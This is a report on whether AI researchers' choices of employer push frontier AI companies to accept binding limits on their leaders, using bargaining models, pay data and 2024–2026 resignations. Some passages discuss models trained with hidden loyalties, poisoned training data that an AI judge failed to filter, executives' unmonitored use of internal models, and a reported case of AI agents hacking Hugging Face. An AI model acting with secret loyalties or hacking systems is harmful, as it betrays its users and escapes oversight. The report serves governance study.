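# Whether safety-minded researchers' choice of employer leads AI companies to limit their leaders' power

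## What counts as a limit on an AI company's leaders

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for a small pool of researchers who can train them. Many of these researchers think the technology is dangerous, and some worry as much about who will control it as about whether it can be controlled. Because they have a choice of employers, they could in principle make companies accept rules that restrain top executives by leaving, threatening to leave, or joining a company whose leaders are accountable to someone. Whether this happens in practice depends on labour markets and corporate law as much as on AI.

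In this report, a safety-minded researcher is a technical or policy employee who gives heavy weight to the risks of advanced AI when deciding where to work. The definition doesn't depend on job title, so an engineer on a training team may qualify and someone on a safety team may not. A limit on leaders is a rule or arrangement that stops a company's top executives or founders from doing something they would otherwise be free to do.

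Limits matter because an AI company's leaders can use its strongest models before anyone outside has seen them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, notes that internal models may run with weaker safety constraints than public ones, and that access sometimes extends only to select teams or executives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists among the dangers that people inside a company could use such models to carry out large cyberattacks or develop bioweapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, as Fortune (2026) reported, though his discomfort does not restrain him. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, just after authoritarian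 governments.

Staff can limit leaders' power because they are one of the few groups that leaders both depend on and cannot easily hide things from. Leaders need staff to train, run and fix the model, though they may depend on them less as companies hand research work to AI agents, a process that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes.

### Safety rules, staff protections and limits on leaders

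When a company says it has strengthened its governance, it may mean any of three quite different things.

Limits on an AI company's leaders determine who can overrule or remove the chief executive and what executives may do with the company's own models. They differ from safety rules for models, under which the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and holds the model back or adds safeguards if the results are bad. They also differ from protections for staff, which cover what employees may say and do, such as whether they can criticise the company in public or take a concern to a regulator.

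A company can test every model carefully and let its staff say what they like on social media, and its chief executive can still run an unreleased model for any purpose, with the safeguards off, without breaking any rule.

The categories overlap. A testing rule becomes a limit on leaders once someone other than the chief executive has the power to block a release. Free speech for staff may expose an executive who abuses the models, but it stops the abuse only if somebody can act on what is exposed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses partly similar categories. It separates model-level risks such as dangerous capabilities, system-level risks such as poor access controls and logging, and governance-level risks such as weak board oversight. Placing logging at the system level makes sense for an auditor. This section instead classifies a rule by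 whom it restrains, so a log of who used a model is a limit on leaders if it covers the chief executive, and only a security measure if it covers engineers alone.

An OpenAI investor told the reporter Maria Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026). Even if the investor is right, a chief executive could do much of this and still answer to nobody inside the company.

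### Controls that would restrain an executive

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, offers useful, concrete controls. The paper notes that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people, such as soldiers, officials or engineers, who might refuse. AI systems that can do their work remove that obstacle. A leader might have systems that are openly loyal, systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match. The controls most relevant to company executives are logs of model use, approval by more than one person, checks for hidden loyalties, and independent boards.

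Logging means that the company records each use of its powerful internal models, including by executives, and that someone reads the records. Security teams already take this approach to spies and thieves, but executives are harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence any internal review of that access. So a log restrains chief executives only if they can't switch it off or edit it and the person reading it doesn't depend on them for a job.

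Requiring several people to approve a decision keeps any one of them from acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne propose this for putting a new model into service. More than one person would sign off, someone independent would check that the running model matches the approved copy, and the company would keep a record of who agreed and what testing they had seen. An executive who uses a model internally before launch might not face any of these checks, so the rule would have to cover internal use as well. Two approvers who report to the same boss would also provide little more protection than one.

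A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve one person's interests while appearing to work normally for everybody else. Testers can look for this by probing the model's behaviour or by studying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but neither method is mature. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and planning ability for the most sophisticated kind of loyalty, but expect this may change soon. They also cite an experiment on poisoned training data in which an AI judge failed to filter out the bad examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Inspecting the data will therefore not catch everything, and a chief executive is unusually well placed to decide who inspects it.

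Unlike logs or a second-signature requirement, an independent board can dismiss the chief executive. Its independence depends on who can appoint and replace the directors. If the chief executive chose them, or can replace them by voting a large block of shares, they are closer to advisers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one attempt to address this problem. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of directors. A board also needs access to the logs, because otherwise directors have to rely on executives' own accounts of what they did with a model.

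Anthropic has also tried to build a limit into the model itself. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's next sentence: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

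On paper, this passage, which Anthropic wrote, restrains the company's leaders, but it is less clear how far it would hold. Claude's first priority under the constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, so Claude may decline a request but presumably shouldn't fight its own retraining. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult, because the document is a second draft at best and circumstances will change. That seems right, but it also means the leaders can rewrite the passage that restrains them. They wouldn't need to if the company kept an internal version of the model with weaker constraints, which is the kind of thing Apollo Research worries about.

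### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for what unhappy staff can do. When a firm, party or state gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). For a researcher, exit means leaving an employer, or refusing to join it, because of how it behaves. Voice means trying to change the employer by complaint, petition or public criticism, and it doesn't require anyone to resign. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, Curi reported. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributed his retreat to employees.

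Easy exit can weaken the pressure on an organisation to improve, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained the loudest. In Hirschman's best-known example, the Nigerian railway went on performing badly even though lorries competed with it on long hauls. The shippers who would have made the most trouble switched to lorries, and the railway could do without their business because the state backed it. Similarly, when the strongest objectors resign from an AI company, the average opinion among the remaining staff moves towards the leaders' without anyone changing their mind.

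Exit can also strengthen voice. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could easily leave, and Hirschman valued loyalty partly because it keeps such people around long enough to complain. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply written around the book's fiftieth anniversary, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but less so when leaving is possible but difficult. It also stresses that leaders learn from voice where they have gone too far and what they should do about it. They learn much less from a resignation without an explanation. If the argument transfers to AI companies, leaders will be less responsive to researchers who could get another job but would give up money, colleagues or half-finished work to take it, and many researchers are in that position.

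### From a resignation to a rule

For researchers' choice of employer to limit a company's leaders, five things have to happen in a row.

1. Researchers care about governance, meaning who can overrule the leaders, and not only about whether the models are safe.
2. They have somewhere else to go, and the alternative has stronger governance. A move between two companies whose chief executives are equally free of checks puts no pressure on either to adopt any.
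3. Their absence costs the company something. This turns on replaceability, or how easily the employer can fill the role with someone as capable.
4. The leaders respond by giving ground on their own power. They could instead raise pay, improve model testing, or hire people who mind less.
5. The response becomes a limit that outlasts the leaders' willingness to accept it.

Each step sounds plausible, but if each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold only about one time in six. These numbers are made up, and the real ones surely differ from company to company. This is a reason to assess each step separately, since good evidence for the third (researchers are scarce and expensive) is little evidence for the fifth.

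Researchers' choice of employer can also lead a company to limit its leaders' power without a visible resignation. Leaders who expect people to quit may make concessions before anyone does, and a researcher who turns down a job offer over governance usually leaves no public record. A shortage of dramatic departures is therefore weak evidence that researchers have no influence, though it isn't evidence that they have any.

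### Grading the outcome and finding the cause

A company may respond with a statement that commits its leaders to nothing specific, such as the chief executive writing that no one person should control advanced AI. It may adopt a revocable policy, which is a rule that the leaders it restrains can change or drop by themselves. Or it may accept a binding limit, which someone other than the leaders can enforce, such as a court, a regulator, a trust or an independent board majority. The passage about illegitimate power in Claude's constitution is unusually direct, but it is a revocable policy.

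A policy that leaders can revoke still limits them somewhat, because dropping a published rule would embarrass the company and perhaps lead to more resignations. But the rule holds only as long as the leaders consider those consequences too serious to accept, and they will be most tempted to drop it in the situation it was written for.

The grade does not show why the company acted. Before crediting researchers with a change, one would want to know whether they demanded that change, whether it came after they acted, and whether regulators, safety incidents or investors would have produced it anyway. One would also want to know whether the change has lasted, because if a rule disappears along with the news coverage, the company probably adopted it because of the coverage.

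The question about other causes is the hardest to answer. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson attributed the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. Sources close to the AI companies said executives had also adapted to political backlash and scrutiny of safety incidents. All of these explanations could be true, and the employees and the spokesperson each had a reason to prefer their own.

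An invented case illustrates the tests. In March, staff at a company called Halden learn that the chief executive has been using an unreleased model without safeguards to plan a campaign against a troublesome director. Fifty researchers sign a letter asking for an outside auditor to hold logs of all executive use. In April, eight of them resign and say why. In May, the chief executive writes that nobody at Halden is above the rules, which counts as a statement. In June, the company begins logging executives' use of its models, with the logs kept by the head of security, who reports to the chief executive. This counts as a revocable policy because the chief executive can end it with one email.

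In July a regulator opens an inquiry into Halden's internal models. In October the shareholders give Halden a binding limit by amending its charter. Directors whom the chief executive can neither appoint nor remove now receive the logs, and only they can change the logging rule.

The researchers can reasonably claim credit for the June policy. They asked for logs and got them two months after the resignations, before any regulator had taken an interest. Their influence on the October amendment is harder to judge. The amendment comes closer to what the letter demanded, but it followed the inquiry, and nervous investors might have insisted on it even if all eight had stayed. The order of events alone can't show whether the resignations led to the amendment, but minutes of the shareholders' discussions would help. If, a year later, the independent directors let the chief executive exempt "security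 testing" from the logs and decide what that term covers, the chief executive could once again use an unreleased model without leaving a record, even though the charter's wording had not changed.

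## How much bargaining power safety-minded researchers have

A company has a reason to accept a limit on its leaders when the researchers it would otherwise lose are worth more than the freedom the leaders would give up. As an inequality, accepting the limit pays when

N × (d₀ − d₁) × c > L

N is the number of key researchers, d₀ is the share of them who leave each year without the limit, and d₁ is the share who leave each year with it. Each departure costs the company c, and L is the yearly value the leaders place on the freedom they would lose under the limit.

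Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 200 key researchers and 10% of them leave each year, but only 7% would leave if an independent board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board would then prevent six departures a year. If each departure costs the company $20 million in delayed work, recruitment and know-how carried to rivals, the board is worth $120 million a year.

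The leaders may still refuse, because the company gets the $120 million while they personally lose control. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, its seven co-founders each held a stake worth about $19.9 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*). A founder with that stake, about 1.3% of the company, would gain roughly $1.6 million a year from the six researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no equity and a salary of $76,000, so he would have gained nothing directly. A leader who expects to oversee the most important technology of the century, and thinks rivals would handle it worse, could easily value control at far more than $1.6 million a year.

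The company may also be able to keep the same six people more cheaply by raising pay. If that took a raise of $300,000 for each of the 200 researchers, it would cost $60 million. Leaders who value their freedom at $80 million would then choose the raise, even though the limit passes the test above. So researchers have leverage over governance only to the extent that higher pay wouldn't keep them.

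The result depends heavily on how easily the researchers can be replaced and on the number of acceptable rivals, meaning other employers with stronger governance. The table below varies both while keeping the number of researchers at 200. All its numbers are invented.

| Acceptable rivals | Departures prevented a year | Hard to replace ($20m lost each) | Partly replaceable ($10m lost each) | Easy to replace ($2m lost each) |
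| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | $20m | $10m | $2m |
| One | 6 | $120m | $60m | $12m |
| Three | 10 | $200m | $100m | $20m |

If no rival is acceptable to them, most researchers who dislike how the company is run will stay, and only a few will leave the industry. Leaders who value their freedom at $150 million a year would accept limits on their power in one of the nine cases.

The model doesn't account for researchers leaving together. If six people resign over a year, a company can spread their work among the remaining staff, but sixty resignations in one week might stop a training run. Each departure does more damage when more people leave at once, so a joint threat is much stronger than the same resignations one by one. It is also harder to organise, because each researcher who leaves bears the whole loss from leaving but shares the benefit with everybody who stays.

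### What a departure costs

Pay is the best-documented evidence of how much companies want these people. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-2025 Meta, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) relayed reports of a $250 million deal for a researcher named Deitke and an offer to Andrew Tulloch of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputed. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that such high pay was limited to a small number of leadership roles, and that the much-discussed $100 million was total pay for some hires, not a signing bonus.

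Ordinary staff at the leading companies also earn a great deal. Fortune reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports, from the company's updated prospectus, that Anthropic's average cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged over all staff, from researchers to lawyers.

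High pay shows that researchers are scarce, but it doesn't directly show how much a company would lose if one left. If a researcher is worth $25 million a year to a company that pays them $24 million, the company loses $1 million a year when they leave, plus the cost of finding a replacement. Some researchers may already have used most of their bargaining power to get higher pay, which leaves them less for negotiating over governance.

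There are reasons to think a large gap remains between what AI companies pay researchers and what those researchers are worth to them. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, Ning (2026) argues that employers price a researcher by what they would lose if a rival hired that person. A failed training run can waste enormous sums, so someone who prevents one is cheap at several million. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Ning also thinks the premium depends more on the position than on the person. If the hardest problem shifts from training models to something else, employers will pay less for the same researcher, even though their ability hasn't changed.

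Departing researchers also take knowledge with them. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China, says that much of a model's success depends on a "recipe" of data mixtures, model sizes and training tricks that staff learn through expensive failures. A company that hires one of them gets the recipe without paying for the failures. Some candidates disclose their team's methods in job interviews. Losing this knowledge makes the first departure more damaging to the old employer, but later ones should be less damaging, because a rival that already has the recipe gains less from the next recruit.

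A headhunter quoted in the same report estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Another says each large Chinese company has only 10 to 20 people on packages above 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million. If American companies are similar, 200 is too high an estimate of the irreplaceable researchers at a single firm. With 20, the same fall in departures would mean 0.6 fewer departures a year, and each researcher retained would have to be worth $200 million for the total to reach $120 million.

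Below that level, companies seem able to cope with a lot of turnover. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures Ning cites from the data provider People in AI. The figures don't show whether the new hires were as good as the people who left.

Even the full benefit of $120 million a year in the example is small for a company the size of Anthropic. Kabir reports that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $122 million a day. Departures would probably have to threaten the next model or the company's lead over a rival to worry its leaders.

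### Safety specialists and the people who train models

Safety specialists probably have less leverage than researchers who make models more capable, because keeping a training run from failing saves the company money at once, while testing a finished model for deception may delay its release. A leader in a hurry might even be glad to see a persistent critic go. In the worked example, if all six people were safety specialists whose departures cost $4 million each, the limit would be worth $24 million a year, a fifth of the original figure.

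Safety specialists are scarce too. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety. But scarcity gives these specialists leverage only over employers that badly want their work.

Safety research sometimes improves a company's products. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped turn raw language models into usable products. Specialists who do work like this are hard to distinguish from other valuable engineers. Safety researchers may also know what a company's tests found, so their resignations can attract attention that an engineer's would not. Whether that attention hurts the company depends on how customers, investors or lawmakers react.

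Safety-minded researchers have the most bargaining power when they train the models, and some of them do. Curi reported in October 2026 that the researchers who have publicly clashed with their companies' strategies include some of the best-paid and most sought-after scientists in the field. She also reported that OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so the company is plainly willing to lose some staff. Nobody knows how many people on the training teams would resign over who controls the company, as opposed to how it tests its models.

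### Whether people accept less pay for an employer's purpose

People can say they care about an employer's conduct without being willing to take a lower salary for it. Economists have tried to measure that willingness by looking at the wages people accept.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral posts. Some employers let their scientists publish and others didn't. Because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, Stern compared offers made to the same person. The offers with more scientific freedom paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The sample was small. Publishing also helps a scientist's career, so scientists may accept part of the pay cut in return for higher earnings later.

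People also vary widely around the average. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more, while those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the job market wanted less.

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) use much more data. They asked 300 people to rate 95 economic sectors by environmental sustainability, then linked the ratings to records of the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The records include scores from military enlistment tests, which let the researchers compare men with similar measured ability in the same occupation and year. Men in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8% less. For generic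 occupations, which exist in nearly every sector, the gap was about 13%.

Workers who moved between the two kinds of sector earned about 5% less in the sustainable ones, which did not make up for the lower pay with shorter hours or faster raises. Firms with the highest environmental ratings paid about 4% less than their peers in the same industry. This is the most useful figure here, because an AI researcher usually chooses between companies in one industry.

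In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Vanessa Burbano offered short jobs on two online marketplaces and randomly varied whether workers learned about the employer's social responsibility. This information cut wage bids by 44% in one experiment. In the other, it reduced them only marginally on average, but the best performers didn't ask for the extra pay they otherwise would have. Random assignment makes the cause clearer than in the Swedish data, but results from a few hours of online work may not apply to careers.

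If a limit on leaders earned Anthropic the 4% discount, the company would save about $256 million a year, twice the benefit in the worked example. This estimate is not a forecast. It is based on staff costs of $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reported from the prospectus.

The Swedish workers were responding to companies' effect on the environment rather than to their governance. Krueger and colleagues chose the environment partly because most people can judge it but find differences in governance much harder to assess. Most people have a view on whether mining or rail is worse for the environment, but few could say whether a company's chief executive can replace its directors.

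Pay levels also differ, and it isn't obvious whether giving up 4% of a Swedish salary is easier or harder than giving up 4% of several million dollars. A good reputation alone might also let a company pay less. In the Swedish data, wages were higher in years when bad news damaged a firm's reputation, which fits this explanation. If researchers respond in the same way, a revocable policy would attract them about as well as a binding limit, and leaders would give up much less.

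### Unvested shares and the effect of a listing

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages. Under a common four-year startup schedule, a quarter of the shares vest at the end of the first year and the rest vest in instalments. Employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares. For example, a researcher with a hypothetical $8 million grant who resigns after 18 months would keep $3 million of it and forfeit $5 million. If the share price had tripled, the forfeited shares would be worth $15 million. Staff therefore lose more money by leaving over a company's conduct when its share price has risen.

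Competition weakens this hold because a rival can compensate a recruit for the forfeited shares. Meta's 2025 packages often included stock that vested immediately. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped making new hires wait six months for their first shares. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, a commentary by Carta, which sells equity software, gives the reasoning that missing a top recruit is a bigger risk than someone leaving after six months with a lot of money. The change was reportedly meant to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares. It should also make it easier for new hires to criticise the company, as well as to leave it, since they have less to lose.

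Vested shares can also discourage employees from leaving. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when it arranges or permits a sale, and OpenAI's exit contracts once put even the vested equity of people who left at risk. But in October 2025 OpenAI arranged a $6.6 billion share sale in which more than 600 current and former employees took part, according to *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

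A public listing lets staff sell shares in a market that the company doesn't run, though usually after a delay. Fore reported that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. Huxiu adds that most ordinary employees must use preset trading plans with a 60-day wait. Fore puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, although early hires pull up that average.

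Somebody with $20 million in the bank can resign over governance without worrying about what the next job pays, but they can also resign because they are tired. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of a wave of departures. Even a large one would be hard to interpret without knowing why people left.

Newer staff gain much less freedom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median Anthropic employee has been there about nine months, and Ning gives a similar figure for its researchers. If shares only start to vest after a year, more than half of them would have no vested shares from their first grant. For them, the main effect of the listing is that the shares they would forfeit by leaving now have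 a public price.

Company shares can discourage researchers from resigning even if they don't care about personal wealth. Anthropic has many staff with ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where their money does the most good, and about half of employees take part in a scheme that matches donations of shares, according to Huxiu. Researchers who plan to give the money away would have less to donate if they resigned.

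The prospect of wealth may also change who applies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports friction involving effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". Anthropic has asked candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore). If more recruits come for the money, fewer will leave over governance. Shares also don't give staff much formal power, since the special class that Anthropic created for employees carries votes only on "certain limited matters" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

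### When AI does more of the research

Researchers have this bargaining power only if leaders need them. If AI systems can design experiments, run them and decide what to try next, a company needs fewer key people and loses less when one of them leaves. In the extreme case, the work would continue even if every researcher resigned. The company therefore gains less by accepting limits on its leaders' power, however strongly its researchers feel about them.

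Anthropic is openly trying to automate its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and as claiming that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. Yang also reports that personnel costs fell from more than twice revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This drop is weaker evidence of automation than it looks, because a successful software company's revenue normally grows faster than its payroll even without it.

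The same prospectus also contains evidence that Anthropic still depends on its staff. Its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and share awards accounted for $1.1 billion of its staff costs in the third quarter alone. Part of that expense probably reflects older grants, but a company that could already do without its people would be unlikely to hire this fast. Curi wrote in October 2026 that the best researchers were still in extraordinarily short supply.

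Automation could also make the remaining researchers more powerful for a while. Suppose the number of key people in the worked example falls from 200 to 50, but each now directs hundreds of AI agents and costs $60 million to lose. The same fall in the departure rate would then be worth $90 million a year (50 × 0.03 × $60 million), not far below the original figure. If the agents need little direction and a departure costs only $5 million, the benefit drops to $7.5 million a year. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether human judgement about what to try stays scarce after the rest of the work becomes cheap. In either case, leaders would find it easier to choose 50 people who share their views than 200.

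Researchers who expect their leverage to shrink should want binding limits now, because those limits can stay in force after leaders stop needing the researchers. Leaders who expect this too have a reason to wait and, in the meantime, offer only policies they can revoke later.

### The November 2023 threat to leave OpenAI

Staff may also use their bargaining power to weaken limits on a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

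## What companies did after researchers resigned

Unlike the staff who won Altman's return in November 2023, researchers who have since left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety have mostly left one at a time, and few asked for anything specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that colleagues who left were "sort of individually giving up".

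### OpenAI in 2024

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He later told a US Senate subcommittee that he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. His statement implies that someone else should have a say in those decisions, but not who.

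Kokotajlo complained more directly about leaders' power. He told Goldman that his doubts began before the boardroom fight, but that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal". Afterwards it felt to him as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power", though he admitted he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes. He also described a chilling effect on research about AI risk, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what OpenAI published. His refusal to sign an exit contract helped change how the company treats departing employees, which protects staff but doesn't limit leaders' power.

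Superalignment's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely under its current leaders. He did not object to Altman's power, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. The message is weak evidence of why he left, because departing co-founders tend to be polite and OpenAI's exit contracts at the time discouraged criticism.

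Leike gave reasons for resigning. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next models. Altman could have agreed to all of this without giving up any power.

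Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each model, and that it was fine if meeting the safety standard delayed releases. In the passages Axios quotes, they don't say who would decide whether a model had met the standard. OpenAI closed Superalignment and spread its work across other teams.

Later in May the company created a safety and security committee to make recommendations, with Altman among its members. In September it removed him from the committee, put Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just joined the board, in charge, and gave the committee authority to delay releases. The September changes came closer to what Kokotajlo's complaint called for than anything else that followed these resignations. Directors other than the chief executive could now stop him from launching a model, which is a binding limit.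 The limit is narrow, because a chief executive can use a model inside the company without launching it.

It is hard to say how much the researchers influenced OpenAI's decision to create the committee. OpenAI announced it less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, but he had asked for resources rather than a committee. By the time the committee gained its stronger powers, five US senators had written to Altman with questions about safety, which the resignations probably helped to prompt. OpenAI may also have wanted a more respectable safety process before its next models, regardless of who had left.

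Researchers kept leaving over the summer. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He had left four months earlier and was counting from outside, but his estimate is believable. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo and Saunders bring the total to twelve, close to the 14 departures his estimate implies.

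In October Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years. He led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he no longer worked in the industry. He wanted regulation to correct companies' incentives to cut corners, but he wasn't attacking Altman, who had commented on a draft of his announcement. OpenAI had also been handing parts of Brundage's job to newer senior staff, and Meyer suggests that losing his economics group may have finally prompted him to leave.

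OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team too. It offered Brundage money, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work, but he hesitated to accept because the offer might compromise his independence.

Twice in 2024, OpenAI lost the head of a safety team and closed the team. Some of the Superalignment staff moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so the closures don't prove that OpenAI wanted less safety research. But safety researchers scattered across other departments usually don't have a leader who can fight for their budget, as a separate team does.

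### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that by February 2026 researchers were publicly resigning from both companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't ask for any rule.

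Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, quit over advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she warned that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people confide to a chatbot. She proposed, among other remedies, independent oversight with binding power over the use of people's conversations. This would have limited OpenAI's executives only in how they used customers' data. OpenAI had just started testing the advertisements and went ahead with them. No sign has emerged that either company changed its governance because of Sharma or Hitzig.

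Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He objected to the race, which might well have continued even if the board could easily have dismissed the chief executive.

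Two of his senior colleagues backed him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

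Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access similar to an employee's. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei presented this as a unilateral commitment, so Anthropic can revoke it. Evaluators might expose an executive who misused a model if their access covered executives' use of models, but they couldn't block a launch or dismiss anyone.

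The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect. But he hadn't asked for evaluators, and Amodei gave other reasons: models' growing ability to build their successors and a string of safety incidents in the industry, including at Anthropic. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Anthropic had probably been preparing the plan already, since four days is very little time to arrange permanent access for outsiders. Coxon may have sped up the announcement or only drawn more attention to it.

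On 30 November Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei denied reacting to any specific incident and said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. The delay puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been. But it is still a decision the leaders made about a model, and they can reverse it.

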